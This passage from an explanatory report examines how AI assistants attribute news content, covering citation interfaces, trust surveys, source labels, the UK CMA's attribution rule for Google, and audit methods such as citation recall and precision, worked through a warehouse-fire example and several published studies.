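Language is another obstacle to checking sources. Assistants in the EBU study were significantly more likely to supply at least one direct link when the question was in English. Georgia's GPB often got English-language summaries, which may be no use to a Georgian reader. An assistant that relies on a foreign article should state the language and show the original passage beside a translation. The reader has to trust the translation, but can check a single sentence fairly easily with a bilingual friend or another translation program.

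### Opening the evidence in steps

Kambhamettu and colleagues designed a more ambitious format that reveals a citation's evidence in stages. When a reader clicks on a sentence, the tool splits it into claims. Choosing a claim brings up coloured bars that show how many excerpts support or oppose it. The bars also separate sources that provide their own evidence from those that cite someone else's. Each bar leads to a list of excerpts, and each excerpt opens its source at the right passage, with a short explanation written by the model. If an excerpt relies on another paper, the reader can open that paper's evidence as well.

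Fifteen doctoral, medical and master's students tried the tool on AI answers about scientific research. Each spent ten minutes examining one claim with it and ten minutes on another with ChatDOC, a chatbot that answers questions about documents and links to passages in them. The researchers had loaded ChatDOC with the same papers, which made it a stronger baseline than bare links. One claim was about how recommendation algorithms affect people's preferences, and the other was about ChatGPT's effect on the diversity of ideas. Afterwards the students rewrote each claim from memory to fit the evidence.

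A grader who didn't know which tool the students had used gave their rewritten claims an average score of 4.00 after they used attribution gradients and 2.87 after they used ChatDOC. The attribution-gradient versions were more specific, accurate and faithful to the evidence. They didn't contain significantly more evidence, so the students seem to have understood it better rather than collected more.

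The students also answered ten questions about whether particular evidence had appeared in their sources. They got 51.3% right after using the gradients and 17.3% after using ChatDOC, with "I don't recall" counted as wrong. The test favored the gradients, because the researchers had picked the test items from what the gradients displayed. They acknowledge this bias, and the comparison of rewritten claims is better evidence.

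Students opened a median of 20 excerpts in the original papers, but the researchers had asked them to review the evidence, and nearly all were used to reading academic papers. News readers are likely to check far less. The prototype is also too slow for a commercial assistant, and the researchers had to track down some of the secondary papers by hand. They tested the whole design at once, so it is unclear which parts helped.

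Some of it would suit news well. A reader who opened article D's version of the sprinkler claim could unfold it to find C, and then the union official. The bars would need more work, because for the claim that four people died, they would show A and C as contradicting E when both are just older. A news version would need a third category for outdated reports, and it would have to merge reprints before counting anything.

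### How often people open citations

The little evidence available suggests that readers rarely click on links to sources. Digiday's *Google expands AI search click data to publishers globally* gives click-through rates from ChatGPT to publishers' sites as generally below 1%, citing a 2025 account of an OpenAI report.

Google reports more favorable figures for its AI search features. It says that nearly a third of clicks from them go to a site the user hasn't visited in the past year, and that half of the sites appearing in them daily get a higher click rate there than from search overall. Neither figure measures how many people click. Google is now giving publishers worldwide their own click data, and the executives and consultants Digiday interviewed expect it to show relatively few visits.

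People who use a chatbot to combine several news articles and save time are unlikely to open every article. In a survey by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, 39% of respondents said AI was faster than other ways of getting news, and 35% used it to compile stories from different outlets.

Clicks are an imperfect measure of checking, though. A reader may open an article out of interest without comparing it with the answer, and another may check a claim by reading a hover card without clicking. If assistants adopted better cards, click rates might fall even as more people checked claims. That would be good for accuracy, but publishers that depend on visits would lose traffic.

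### What a citation does to trust

If few readers open the links, citations affect them mostly through the names of the sources. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026), a comment article in Press Gazette, reports an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK for the AOP, a trade body for online publishers. More than 90% of people trusted the answer when they completely trusted the cited source, compared with about 25% when they neither trusted nor distrusted it and about 10% when they completely distrusted it.

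The AOP's members want AI companies to value their brands, so this finding serves their interests. It is also a correlation between self-reported attitudes, and people who are generally trusting may trust both the outlet and the answer. Still, the gap is very large. The 25% figure is a problem for small outlets, since many readers won't have a view on a local paper they have never heard of, however good its reporting.

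The survey doesn't establish whether a citation raises trust when the cited article doesn't support the answer. Testing that would require showing people the same answer with accurate and inaccurate citations. But readers probably give false citations to well-known outlets at least some of the same trust, because trust in a brand doesn't depend on what a particular article contains, and a reader who never opens the link can't tell whether the article supports the answer.

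Some readers trust AI answers from the start. In the BBC's 2025 research, which the EBU cites, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, as did almost half of those under 35. *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025), based on a survey of six countries, describes trust in AI search answers as "moderate and conditional".

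An outlet's name can make an AI answer more credible, but the outlet can lose some of its reputation when the answer is wrong. People in the BBC research blamed the AI company for errors, but they also thought a trusted outlet should protect how others represent its work, which is hard to do when the outlet never saw the answer. 42% of UK adults said errors would make them trust the original source less. They were predicting their own behaviour, and the real damage may be smaller because many errors go unnoticed. Such errors are fairly common. In the EBU study, 15% of the answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's content misrepresented it through significant inaccuracies.

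An assistant can also harm an outlet by saying that the outlet has nothing on a subject. ChatGPT falsely told ZDF that the broadcaster had no information on the World Cup, and Perplexity did the same when asked about Vladimir Putin. ZDF said such statements damaged its reputation.

A hover card gives outlets some protection, because it lets readers compare the outlet's own words with the assistant's.

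### Labels for answers and for outlets

The IPPR, a British think tank, wants AI news content to carry standard "nutrition labels" that tell users how the assistant selected its sources and give them more choice over the result. NewsGuard uses the same phrase for its reports on the reliability of individual news sites.

The IPPR bases its argument on how concentrated the sources are. Tobitt reports that, on average, 34% of each tool's journalistic citations went to a single news brand, about four times the share of the next most cited brand.

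| Tool | Most-cited news brand | Share of news links |
|---|---|---|
| Google AI Overviews | BBC | 41% |
| Gemini | The Guardian | 37% |
| Perplexity | BBC | 31% |
| ChatGPT | The Guardian | 27% |

ChatGPT and Gemini didn't cite the BBC. The BBC blocks AI companies' crawlers, while The Guardian has a licensing deal with OpenAI. A reader comparing two assistants wouldn't know that such arrangements might affect what they see. The percentages come from 100 questions that another AI model wrote in late 2025, and the IPPR itself says that the sources can change overnight.

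The IPPR's label is still a proposal, and a label on each answer would do little about this, because a single answer that cites The Guardian looks normal. The pattern shows up only across many answers. A regularly updated page showing which outlets an assistant cites, and which of them its maker pays, would be more informative.

NewsGuard already offers source labels. In May 2026 it announced that its browser extension would show its scores beside every source that ChatGPT and Gemini cite (NewsGuard, 2026). Users have to install the extension themselves, so it probably reaches mostly people who already worry about sources. Ratings could help readers recognize partisan sites that look like local newspapers. In the audit that Novaknown described, chatbots almost never identified these sites as partisan.

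The company went further in June by launching its own chatbot, NewsGuard AI, which uses only sources the company rates as reliable. Stelter (2026) reports in *This chatbot wants to solve AI’s news problem* that the chatbot costs $6 a month after a free introductory period and that the company splits revenue equally with publishers. For *This chatbot wants to be your newsfeed*, Straight Arrow News asked several chatbots for the day's top story and got ten citations from NewsGuard AI, two from Gemini and one from Copilot. A test with one question can't show much, and the additional citations are an improvement only if they support the text.

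#### The case against more labels

A rating describes an outlet, so a reader can't use it to check whether the article supports the sentence. Even if the news agency behind article A had a perfect score, the claim that the chief ruled out arson would still be false. Given the Ipsos results, a high score beside that claim could make more people believe it.

Labels also take up space. The warehouse answer has ten citations in five sentences. If each citation had a reliability score, a date, a language and a paywall symbol, there would be 40 extra marks, and readers would probably ignore them all. It makes more sense to show a warning only when a source is unusual, such as a very old article or a site that hides its owner.

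Whether NewsGuard's ratings of news sites are fair remains unsettled. Its criteria include whether a site verifies information, corrects errors and discloses its ownership and financing, according to FIRE, the free-speech group that represents it in court. Low-scoring sites across the political spectrum have objected to their ratings. In May 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded NewsGuard's records for an inquiry into whether the advertising industry had conspired to deny revenue to disfavoured media. NewsGuard sued in February 2026 and called the inquiry retaliation for its speech, as Bloomberg Government's *NewsGuard Sues FTC Over Probe Into Alleged Advertising Boycotts* (2026) reports. The FTC closed the investigation in April 2026, after three large advertising agencies agreed not to collude in using ratings firms to control where they buy advertising, according to The Washington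 Times (2026).

NewsGuard AI adds a conflict of interest, since a good rating now makes a publisher eligible for a share of the revenue. An AI company that built one firm's scores into its assistant would take on all these disputes. Plain descriptions, such as "owned by a political action committee" or "does not say who runs it," are easier to defend because anyone can check them and decide how much they matter.

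### The UK's attribution rule for Google

Under the UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google must take reasonable steps to attribute publishers' content clearly and accurately in its AI search features, and must give users a clear way to reach that content. The competition regulator imposed these legal duties on 3 June 2026, and Google had until 3 December to comply. Google may also consider user experience, "design aesthetics and source diversity".

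That wording leaves Google a lot of freedom. Many publishers and other respondents had asked for prominent attribution or a minimum standard, but the CMA didn't want to prescribe a design. The rule doesn't mention individual claims or supporting passages, so a well-made source panel might satisfy it.

The CMA also dropped a reference in its earlier draft guidance to content that makes a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google had objected that this wording could force it to show dozens of potentially irrelevant or unreliable sources. The CMA agreed that the term was ambiguous and that identifying such sources was technically difficult. Dropping it was probably the right decision, because a system often can't identify which article a sentence came from, and a long list would have made checking harder.

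Google must also publish an explanation of its approach. *The publisher conduct requirement* (CMA, 2026) lists what this should cover, including how Google selects content for attribution, how it monitors accuracy and how publishers can report mistakes. This explanation is the closest any of these rules come to requiring the IPPR's label, but it will be separate from the answers and few readers are likely to look it up. The CMA decided not to make Google publish figures on factual accuracy, partly because Google's competitors wouldn't have to.

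The attribution duty covers AI Overviews and AI Mode when they answer users in the UK. It doesn't cover other companies' products or Google's separate Gemini assistant, which had by far the worst sourcing record in the EBU study.

Google argued that it already had good reason to attribute content. When the CMA announced its decision, Google said it had added more links within its answers, website previews and subscription labels, according to Press Gazette's *Google regulation crackdown in UK over AI use of publisher content*. These changes are sensible, and the previews are a step towards the hover card.

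Publishers had also asked for a formal way to get misattributions corrected. The CMA rejected this as too onerous for an index of several billion websites, and pointed to Google's existing thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A publisher that is still unhappy can withdraw its content from the AI features, but Google has until March 2027 to let publishers withdraw individual pages.

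## Checking whether an answer is properly attributed

The UK's rule requires Google to explain how it monitors the accuracy of its AI search features, but lets Google choose the method. A useful method has to cover the whole answer, since a reader who checks one claim in the warehouse answer learns little about the other seven. It also has to be specific enough that two people checking the same answer get roughly the same result.

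### An audit by hand

An editor, a researcher or an AI company can check one answer in eight steps:

1. Save the question, the answer, the time and the name of the product. Save a copy of every cited page straight away.
2. List the claims before opening any source, and rewrite each one so that it makes sense alone.
3. Open every citation. Record whether the page supports the claim fully, supports part of it, contradicts it or doesn't mention it.
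4. Decide whether the pages cited for a claim, read together, support all of it.
5. Compare the speaker in the answer with the speaker in the article, and match every quotation word for word.
6. Mark each claim that no cited page contains as an inference, and note what the model added, such as a sum, a cause or a judgement.
7. Rate the harm that each error could do.
8. If a page won't open, record the result as unknown and give the reason.

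The copies matter because pages change quickly. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) used software to compare the claims in Google's AI summaries with the pages the summaries cited. In the climate category, which was mostly weather questions, it found support for only 48% of claims. The forecast pages had often changed in the hours or days before the software collected them, so Google may well have reported the right temperature at the time. A live blog about a fire would cause the same problem.

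When a language model lists the claims to check, it is also more likely to miss one than to misread one. Xu and colleagues had a model list the claims in each summary, and two people checked the lists for 100 summaries. Only 24 of the 1,379 listed claims were faulty, but the lists left out 273 facts, about one in six, which would therefore go unchecked.

The rule about unknowns comes from software design, where Ozturk and Aydiner want AI systems to record an unavailable measurement as unavailable, with a reason, and never as zero. An auditor who marks a citation "unsupported" because the page is paywalled makes the assistant look worse than the evidence justifies, and one who omits the citation without saying so may make the assistant look better.

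### Citation recall and precision

The usual method for scoring such an audit comes from ALCE, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with scoring rules) that Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. They took 3,000 questions from three existing collections and scored how well language models cited passages in their answers.

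Let *s* be a statement in the answer and *C* the set of passages cited for it. Let φ(text, *s*) be a judge's verdict, which is 1 if the text supports the whole statement and 0 if it doesn't. Citation recall is then:

> recall of *s* = 1 if *C* is not empty and φ(all of *C* together, *s*) = 1; otherwise 0

The recall of an answer is the average over its statements. A statement without a citation scores 0, even if it is true.

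Citation precision applies to each citation *c* separately, and it depends on a definition of irrelevance:

> *c* is irrelevant if φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1

> precision of *c* = 1 if the recall of *s* is 1 and *c* is not irrelevant; otherwise 0

A citation is irrelevant only if it can't support the statement by itself and the other citations still support the statement without it. For example, "The reported death toll doubled" needs A and E together, so both citations are relevant.

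Gao and colleagues chose not to penalise redundant citations. They reasoned that human writers often add extra sources for credibility, and that readers may want several for something as important as medical advice.

These scores are most useful for comparing two versions of a system on the same questions. On one of the three collections, ChatGPT scored 73.6% for recall when it was given the passages and cited them as it wrote. When it answered without them and software attached the closest passage afterwards, recall fell to 26.7%, although the answers were nearly as accurate. Those models are long out of date, but the comparison is still a good argument against adding citations after the answer is written.

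### Scoring the warehouse answer

ALCE treats each sentence as a statement. The table uses the eight claims instead, because a sentence can be half right.

| | Claim | Cited | Fully supported? | Citations that count | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A warehouse burned on Monday. | A | Yes | 1 of 1 | A reports the fire |
| 2 | Four people died. | A, E | Yes | 1 of 2 | E gives four deaths; A gives two and adds nothing |
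| 3 | The fire chief ruled out arson. | A | No | 0 of 1 | He had seen no sign of it "so far" |
| 4 | Several outlets report that the sprinklers had been off since March. | C, D | No | 0 of 2 | Both rely on one union official |
| 5 | The owner denies it. | E | Yes | 1 of 1 | E reports the denial |
| 6 | An insurer puts the loss at $40 million. | D | Yes | 1 of 1 | D reports the estimate |
| 7 | The death toll doubled as crews searched. | A, E | No | 0 of 2 | No article links the rise to a search |
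| 8 | The failed sprinklers made the fire deadlier. | none | No | none | Nobody in the articles said so |

Recall is 4 of 8, or 50%, and precision is 4 of 10, or 40%. The two citations on claim 7 score zero, even though A and E support the doubling, because a citation counts toward precision only if its claim is fully supported.

These scores depend partly on how the audit is done. A lenient judge who notices only that two outlets published the sprinkler story would pass claim 4, making recall 5 of 8 and precision 6 of 10. Scoring by sentence, as ALCE does, gives a recall of 2 of 5, because only the sentences about the deaths and the insurer pass. If the auditor couldn't open D, claims 4 and 6 would both be unknown, and recall could only be reported as between 3 and 5 of 8.

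### What the two scores miss

An answer can pass the check even when it attributes a claim to the wrong speaker. Suppose the assistant had replaced claim 4 with "The national daily reports that the sprinklers had been off since March" and cited C. Many judges would accept this because the daily did publish the statement. Recall would rise to 5 of 8, but the answer would no longer mention the union official, who is the only person vouching for the claim.

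Citing a reprint as a separate source can raise an answer's precision score. Article B is a reprint of A, so if the assistant cited both for claim 1, both citations would count as precise, and the answer's precision would rise from 40% to 45% without any new evidence. Gao and colleagues tolerate redundant sources, which is reasonable for an encyclopedia question, but in news an auditor should merge reprints before counting.

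The scores also don't reflect how serious each error is. "As crews searched" is a small embellishment, while claim 8 comes close to accusing the owner of causing deaths. Deleting "as crews searched" would raise recall to 5 of 8 (63%) and precision to 6 of 10. Deleting claim 8 would raise recall only to 4 of 7 (57%) and leave precision unchanged, because claim 8 has no citations. A company trying to raise its scores would therefore fix the embellishment first.

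An assistant can do well on both measures by copying one source instead of combining several. Gao and colleagues tried answering each question with the top search result, or just its first two sentences, and citing that result. The citation scores were almost perfect. The researchers also score fluency and correctness, partly to catch such tricks.

Neither score counts omissions, which may be the larger problem. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) graded 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews on health questions against checklists that physicians had written. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points the overviews lost, and stated errors for 11%. In the warehouse case, an answer that left out the owner's denial would be less fair, but neither score would count the omission.

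For these reasons, an audit should probably publish the recall and precision scores alongside a list of serious errors. The warehouse answer would get a recall of 4 of 8, a precision of 4 of 10, and a list of three serious errors: the invented finding on arson, the false consensus about the sprinklers, and the unsupported claim about deaths.

### Automatic judges

Checking by hand is too slow for a company that produces millions of answers, so most large audits use software to decide whether a page supports a claim. Some use a classifier, a model trained on pairs of texts to predict whether one follows from the other. Others give a large language model the claim, the page and instructions.

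The classifier Gao and colleagues used agreed with human annotators on 85.1% of recall judgements and 77.6% of precision judgements. Agreement on precision was lower partly because the classifier couldn't recognise partial support, where a page backs only part of a claim. This is common in answers that combine several articles, so the weakness matters more for news than one would expect from the overall figure.

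A judge also becomes less reliable once someone optimises for its score. The same researchers had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. In the sample that people also graded, the automatic score rose from 75.3% to 83.9%, but the human score rose only from 74.7% to 79.3%, so nearly half of the automatic gain did not appear in the human score. On a second set of questions, however, the two scores rose by similar amounts.

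#### Correcting a strict judge

Agnoli and colleagues show how to use an imperfect judge responsibly by checking it against human judgments. Their classifier, HallOumi, marked 47.1% of the cited statements it could check as supported. They then judged 100 statements by hand and found 67 supported and 33 unsupported. HallOumi accepted 51 of the supported statements and wrongly accepted 3 of the unsupported ones.

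If *p* is the true share of supported statements, HallOumi's share should be the ones it correctly passes plus the ones it wrongly passes:

> *p* × 51/67 + (1 − *p*) × 3/33 = 0.471

Solving this gives *p* = 0.567, the corrected figure the researchers report, with a 95% interval of 45.3% to 68.6%. The interval is wide because the correction relies on only 100 hand-checked statements. Checking a few hundred more would probably have been worthwhile.

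HallOumi's maker, Oumi, also used this kind of judging in the analysis of AI Overviews for The New York Times. The share of correct answers that the linked sources didn't back up rose from 37% with Gemini 2 to 56% with Gemini 3, while accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. A Google spokesperson objected that the study "uses one AI to grade another on an old benchmark", as quoted in The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026).

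The objection is partly fair, because HallOumi was too strict in the health study and may have been too strict here. But if it was equally strict with both versions, its strictness can't easily explain a rise of 19 points from one to the next. The newer answers would have to be worded in a way that causes the classifier to make more mistakes.

#### Language models as judges

Xu and colleagues got better agreement from a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning. Two annotators checked 100 of its verdicts, 20 for each of the five labels it could assign. After settling their differences, they agreed with 98 and found the other two too generous. But they worked from the references the model had matched to each claim, so they may have been less likely to notice support it had missed.

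Models can agree and still be wrong, and how much they agree depends on the task. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), three models judged whether short answers matched a known correct answer, and they were unanimous on 94.7% of 850 items. When three models sorted the chatbots' errors by cause, they were unanimous on only 54.5%.

Judging attribution lies somewhere between those tasks. Deciding whether E reports four deaths is easy, but deciding whether "ruled out" is a fair version of "no sign so far" requires a kind of reading that models do less consistently. It would be sensible to run an automatic judge on everything and have people check a random sample, to estimate the judge's error rate, as well as every claim about deaths, blame or crime.

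### Six chatbots on same-day news

Suzgun and colleagues ran their test on 14 days in February 2026. Each day they collected articles from six BBC services (English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish) and had a model write 25 multiple-choice questions per service about details in the articles. They put all 2,100 questions to six chatbots with web search on and told them to cite their sources.

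| Chatbot | Answers with at least one link | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.3% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5 | 97.8% | 85.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 96.2% | 90.4% |
| Grok 4 | 88.1% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 86.2% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.31 (p = 0.54), where 1 would mean the chatbots ranked in the same order on both. Citing more often didn't predict being right. But with only six chatbots, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so a moderate link is still possible. The individual cases are more persuasive. GPT-5 almost always supplied a link but got about one question in seven wrong, while Gemini 3 Pro supplied links least often and came third for accuracy.

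Agnoli and colleagues found something similar with far more data. The share of an overview's statements that its sources supported was unrelated to its accuracy and completeness (a correlation of 0.01), though short questions alone showed a weak correlation of 0.06. Overviews without citations also scored about as well as those with them. One possible reason is that Gemini answers largely from its training and finds the links later, but the researchers couldn't test this.

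The accuracy figures in the table are probably higher than users would see, because people don't give a chatbot five options to choose from. When Suzgun and colleagues ran the questions both ways on one day in April, accuracy across the six chatbots was 86.9% with options and about 70% to 71% without. An audit that uses only accurate questions will also miss how much accuracy falls when a question contains a small false premise. Models that had scored 88% to 96% on accurate questions fell to between 19% and 70% on these, and one accepted the false premise 64% of the time.

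#### Errors that a citation check would pass

Over 70% of the chatbots' errors came from the search stage. In 38.8% of cases they failed to find anything relevant enough, and in another 32.7% they found a page on the right subject with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article said that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but chatbots answered from English-language pages that gave 10% to 12%.

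The researchers counted such answers as wrong because the question came from the BBC article. An auditor following the eight steps would open the cited page, find the 10% to 12% and pass the claim. The auditor may be right, since the two figures may describe different things. But someone who had just read the BBC article and wanted to know more would get a number that contradicted it, even though the cited page supported that number.

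Answers could also be correct without crediting the BBC. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while GPT-5, GPT-4o mini and Claude rarely or never did. The BBC restricts AI companies' crawlers, so the difference may reflect compliance with those restrictions more than ability. Recall scores don't measure whether the BBC is credited, because a page from another outlet supports the claim just as well.

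### Google's AI Overviews

Xu and colleagues produced the largest recent count of unsupported claims. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, they entered 55,393 trending searches into Google from a US location. An AI Overview appeared for 7,583 of them. The team collected the text of the cited pages, split the overviews into claims and obtained verdicts on 98,020 of those claims.

| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
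|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states it directly | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |

The last three add up to 11.0%, or about one claim in nine. For instance, the overviews were right about the Artemis II crew flying to the Moon, but one said the mission would orbit it, whereas the cited source said it would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

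Some of the 11% is due to the method. The researchers didn't collect text from social media or YouTube, so a claim that came from a Facebook post would count as omitted. If every doubtful claim in an overview that cited such a site were supported there, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. That is a very generous assumption, and the true figure is probably between 5.3% and 11%.

The method was lenient in another respect, because the judge compared each claim with all the pages that the overview cited, not just the page linked beside the claim. A claim with a link to the wrong page would pass if another cited page supported it. The 89% pass rate is therefore not citation recall as Gao and colleagues define it, and a reader who checked only the nearest link would have found the claim unsupported more than 11% of the time.

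The labels could also give a different result from ALCE for the warehouse fire. Claim 2 cites E, which reports four deaths, and A, which reports two. A judge could label the claim "ambiguous" and count it as a failure, whereas ALCE counts it as supported and penalises only the citation to A. ALCE's treatment is better for a running death toll, because the older report doesn't really contradict the newer one.

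#### A much worse result on health questions

Health had the highest share of supported claims in the study, at 94.8%. Five months later, Agnoli and colleagues estimated that share at 56.7% for the same product on the same broad subject. They asked Google 3,610 questions in September 2026 and received overviews for 96% of them.

The lower support is more likely due to differences in the questions and the checking than to the overviews getting worse. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, most of them a few words long. The health questions came from a test for medical chatbots and had a median length of 31 words, and support fell as questions became more complex. The health study also used the stricter judge and, as far as possible, checked each statement against its own citations. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages advised.

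Even the 56.7% figure excludes 4,996 factual statements that had no citation, which the researchers reported separately. If each of these were scored as zero, as ALCE would do, recall would be about 40%, leaving out the statements whose pages wouldn't open.

Neither study was specifically about news. Just over half of the trending searches were about sport, and political searches produced only 162 overviews, in which 93.7% of the claims were supported.

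### The BBC's two rounds

Few audits have measured the same assistants twice. The BBC tested the same ones in December 2024 and again in May and June 2025, as part of the EBU study. According to the EBU, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers in the first round to 37% of 237 in the second.

A drop of 14 points is too large to be chance with samples of that size, but some of the smaller changes could be, such as the fall in significant accuracy problems from 31% to 25%. The clearest gains were in separating opinion from fact, where significant problems fell from 12% to 3%, and in supplying links. In the first round, 25 answers had no direct link to a source, compared with one in the second. Gemini's sourcing stayed about as bad as before, with significant issues in 47% of its answers to the BBC.

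The two rounds aren't fully comparable because the BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first and free versions in the second. If paid versions are better, the real improvement was larger than 14 points. The EBU also mentions small differences in method and in how it defined the main statistics, which could have made the measured improvement too large or too small.

There doesn't seem to have been a full third round, though one would be valuable. In October 2025 the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, when the EBU called for rules on AI companies at a United Nations side event, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 2025 figures. It also reports that 10% of people in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey used chatbots for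 news.

Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa, a Polish company that researches press readership, came closest to repeating the EBU study. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 60 questions each and presented the results in January 2026. Markowska (2026), who works for the company, reports in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości* that 46% of answers had at least one significant problem, compared with 45% in the EBU study. The rate was 57% for Gemini, 55% for ChatGPT and 25% for Perplexity.

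The match is less impressive than it looks because the Polish test left out Copilot and covered different material. In that test, 33% of answers based on national newspapers had significant problems, compared with 67% of those based on luxury women's magazines. Its sourcing figure of 27% also seems to exclude Gemini, since the results table lists "no sources" for Gemini instead of a percentage. The EBU counted an answer without sources as a sourcing failure, so the Polish figure would have been a good deal higher under the EBU's definition.

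### Why the published rates differ

AI answers fail 11% or 81% of the time, depending on the audit. The rates differ mostly because the auditors counted different things.

| Audit | Unit | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU, 2025 | Answer | An issue of any size | 81% |
| EBU, 2025 | Answer | At least one significant issue | 45% |
| Xu and colleagues | Answer | At least one unsupported claim | 58% |
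| Xu and colleagues | Claim | No support in any cited page, or a conflict | 11% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Cited statement | No support in the cited pages, after correction | 43% |
| Suzgun and colleagues | Question | Wrong option, or no usable answer | 12% |

The measured error rate depends most on whether one counts individual claims or whole answers. Xu and colleagues found that 11% of claims lacked support, but 58.1% of overviews contained at least one such claim. A company will prefer to cite the first figure, and its critics the second. The share of answers with an unsupported claim matters more to someone who reads the whole answer, though longer answers do worse on this measure because they contain more claims.

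The EBU's rate nearly doubles if "some issues" count alongside significant ones. Journalists have to judge how severe an issue must be to count, because no formula can settle it. The broadcasters who rated the answers had a stake in the result, but they also knew their own work better than any outsider and would notice a misquoted minister that a student annotator might miss. Having a few people from outside journalism rate the same answers would show how much this affects the ratings.

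The wording of the question can also change the result. The EBU's prompts asked for one broadcaster's sources, so assistants could claim sources they hadn't used. Suzgun and colleagues didn't ask for the BBC's sources, but they wrote their questions from BBC articles, so they too marked down answers that relied on a different outlet's figures.

A newsroom that wants to know whether an assistant is improving can avoid most of these problems by using the same questions where they still make sense, the same version of the product, the same definition of a claim and the same judge. Reusing questions is difficult for breaking news, because a question about last year's death toll is no longer a useful test. If the newsroom keeps the old answers and the saved pages, it can run any new judge on the old answers and find out how much of any improvement came from the assistant.
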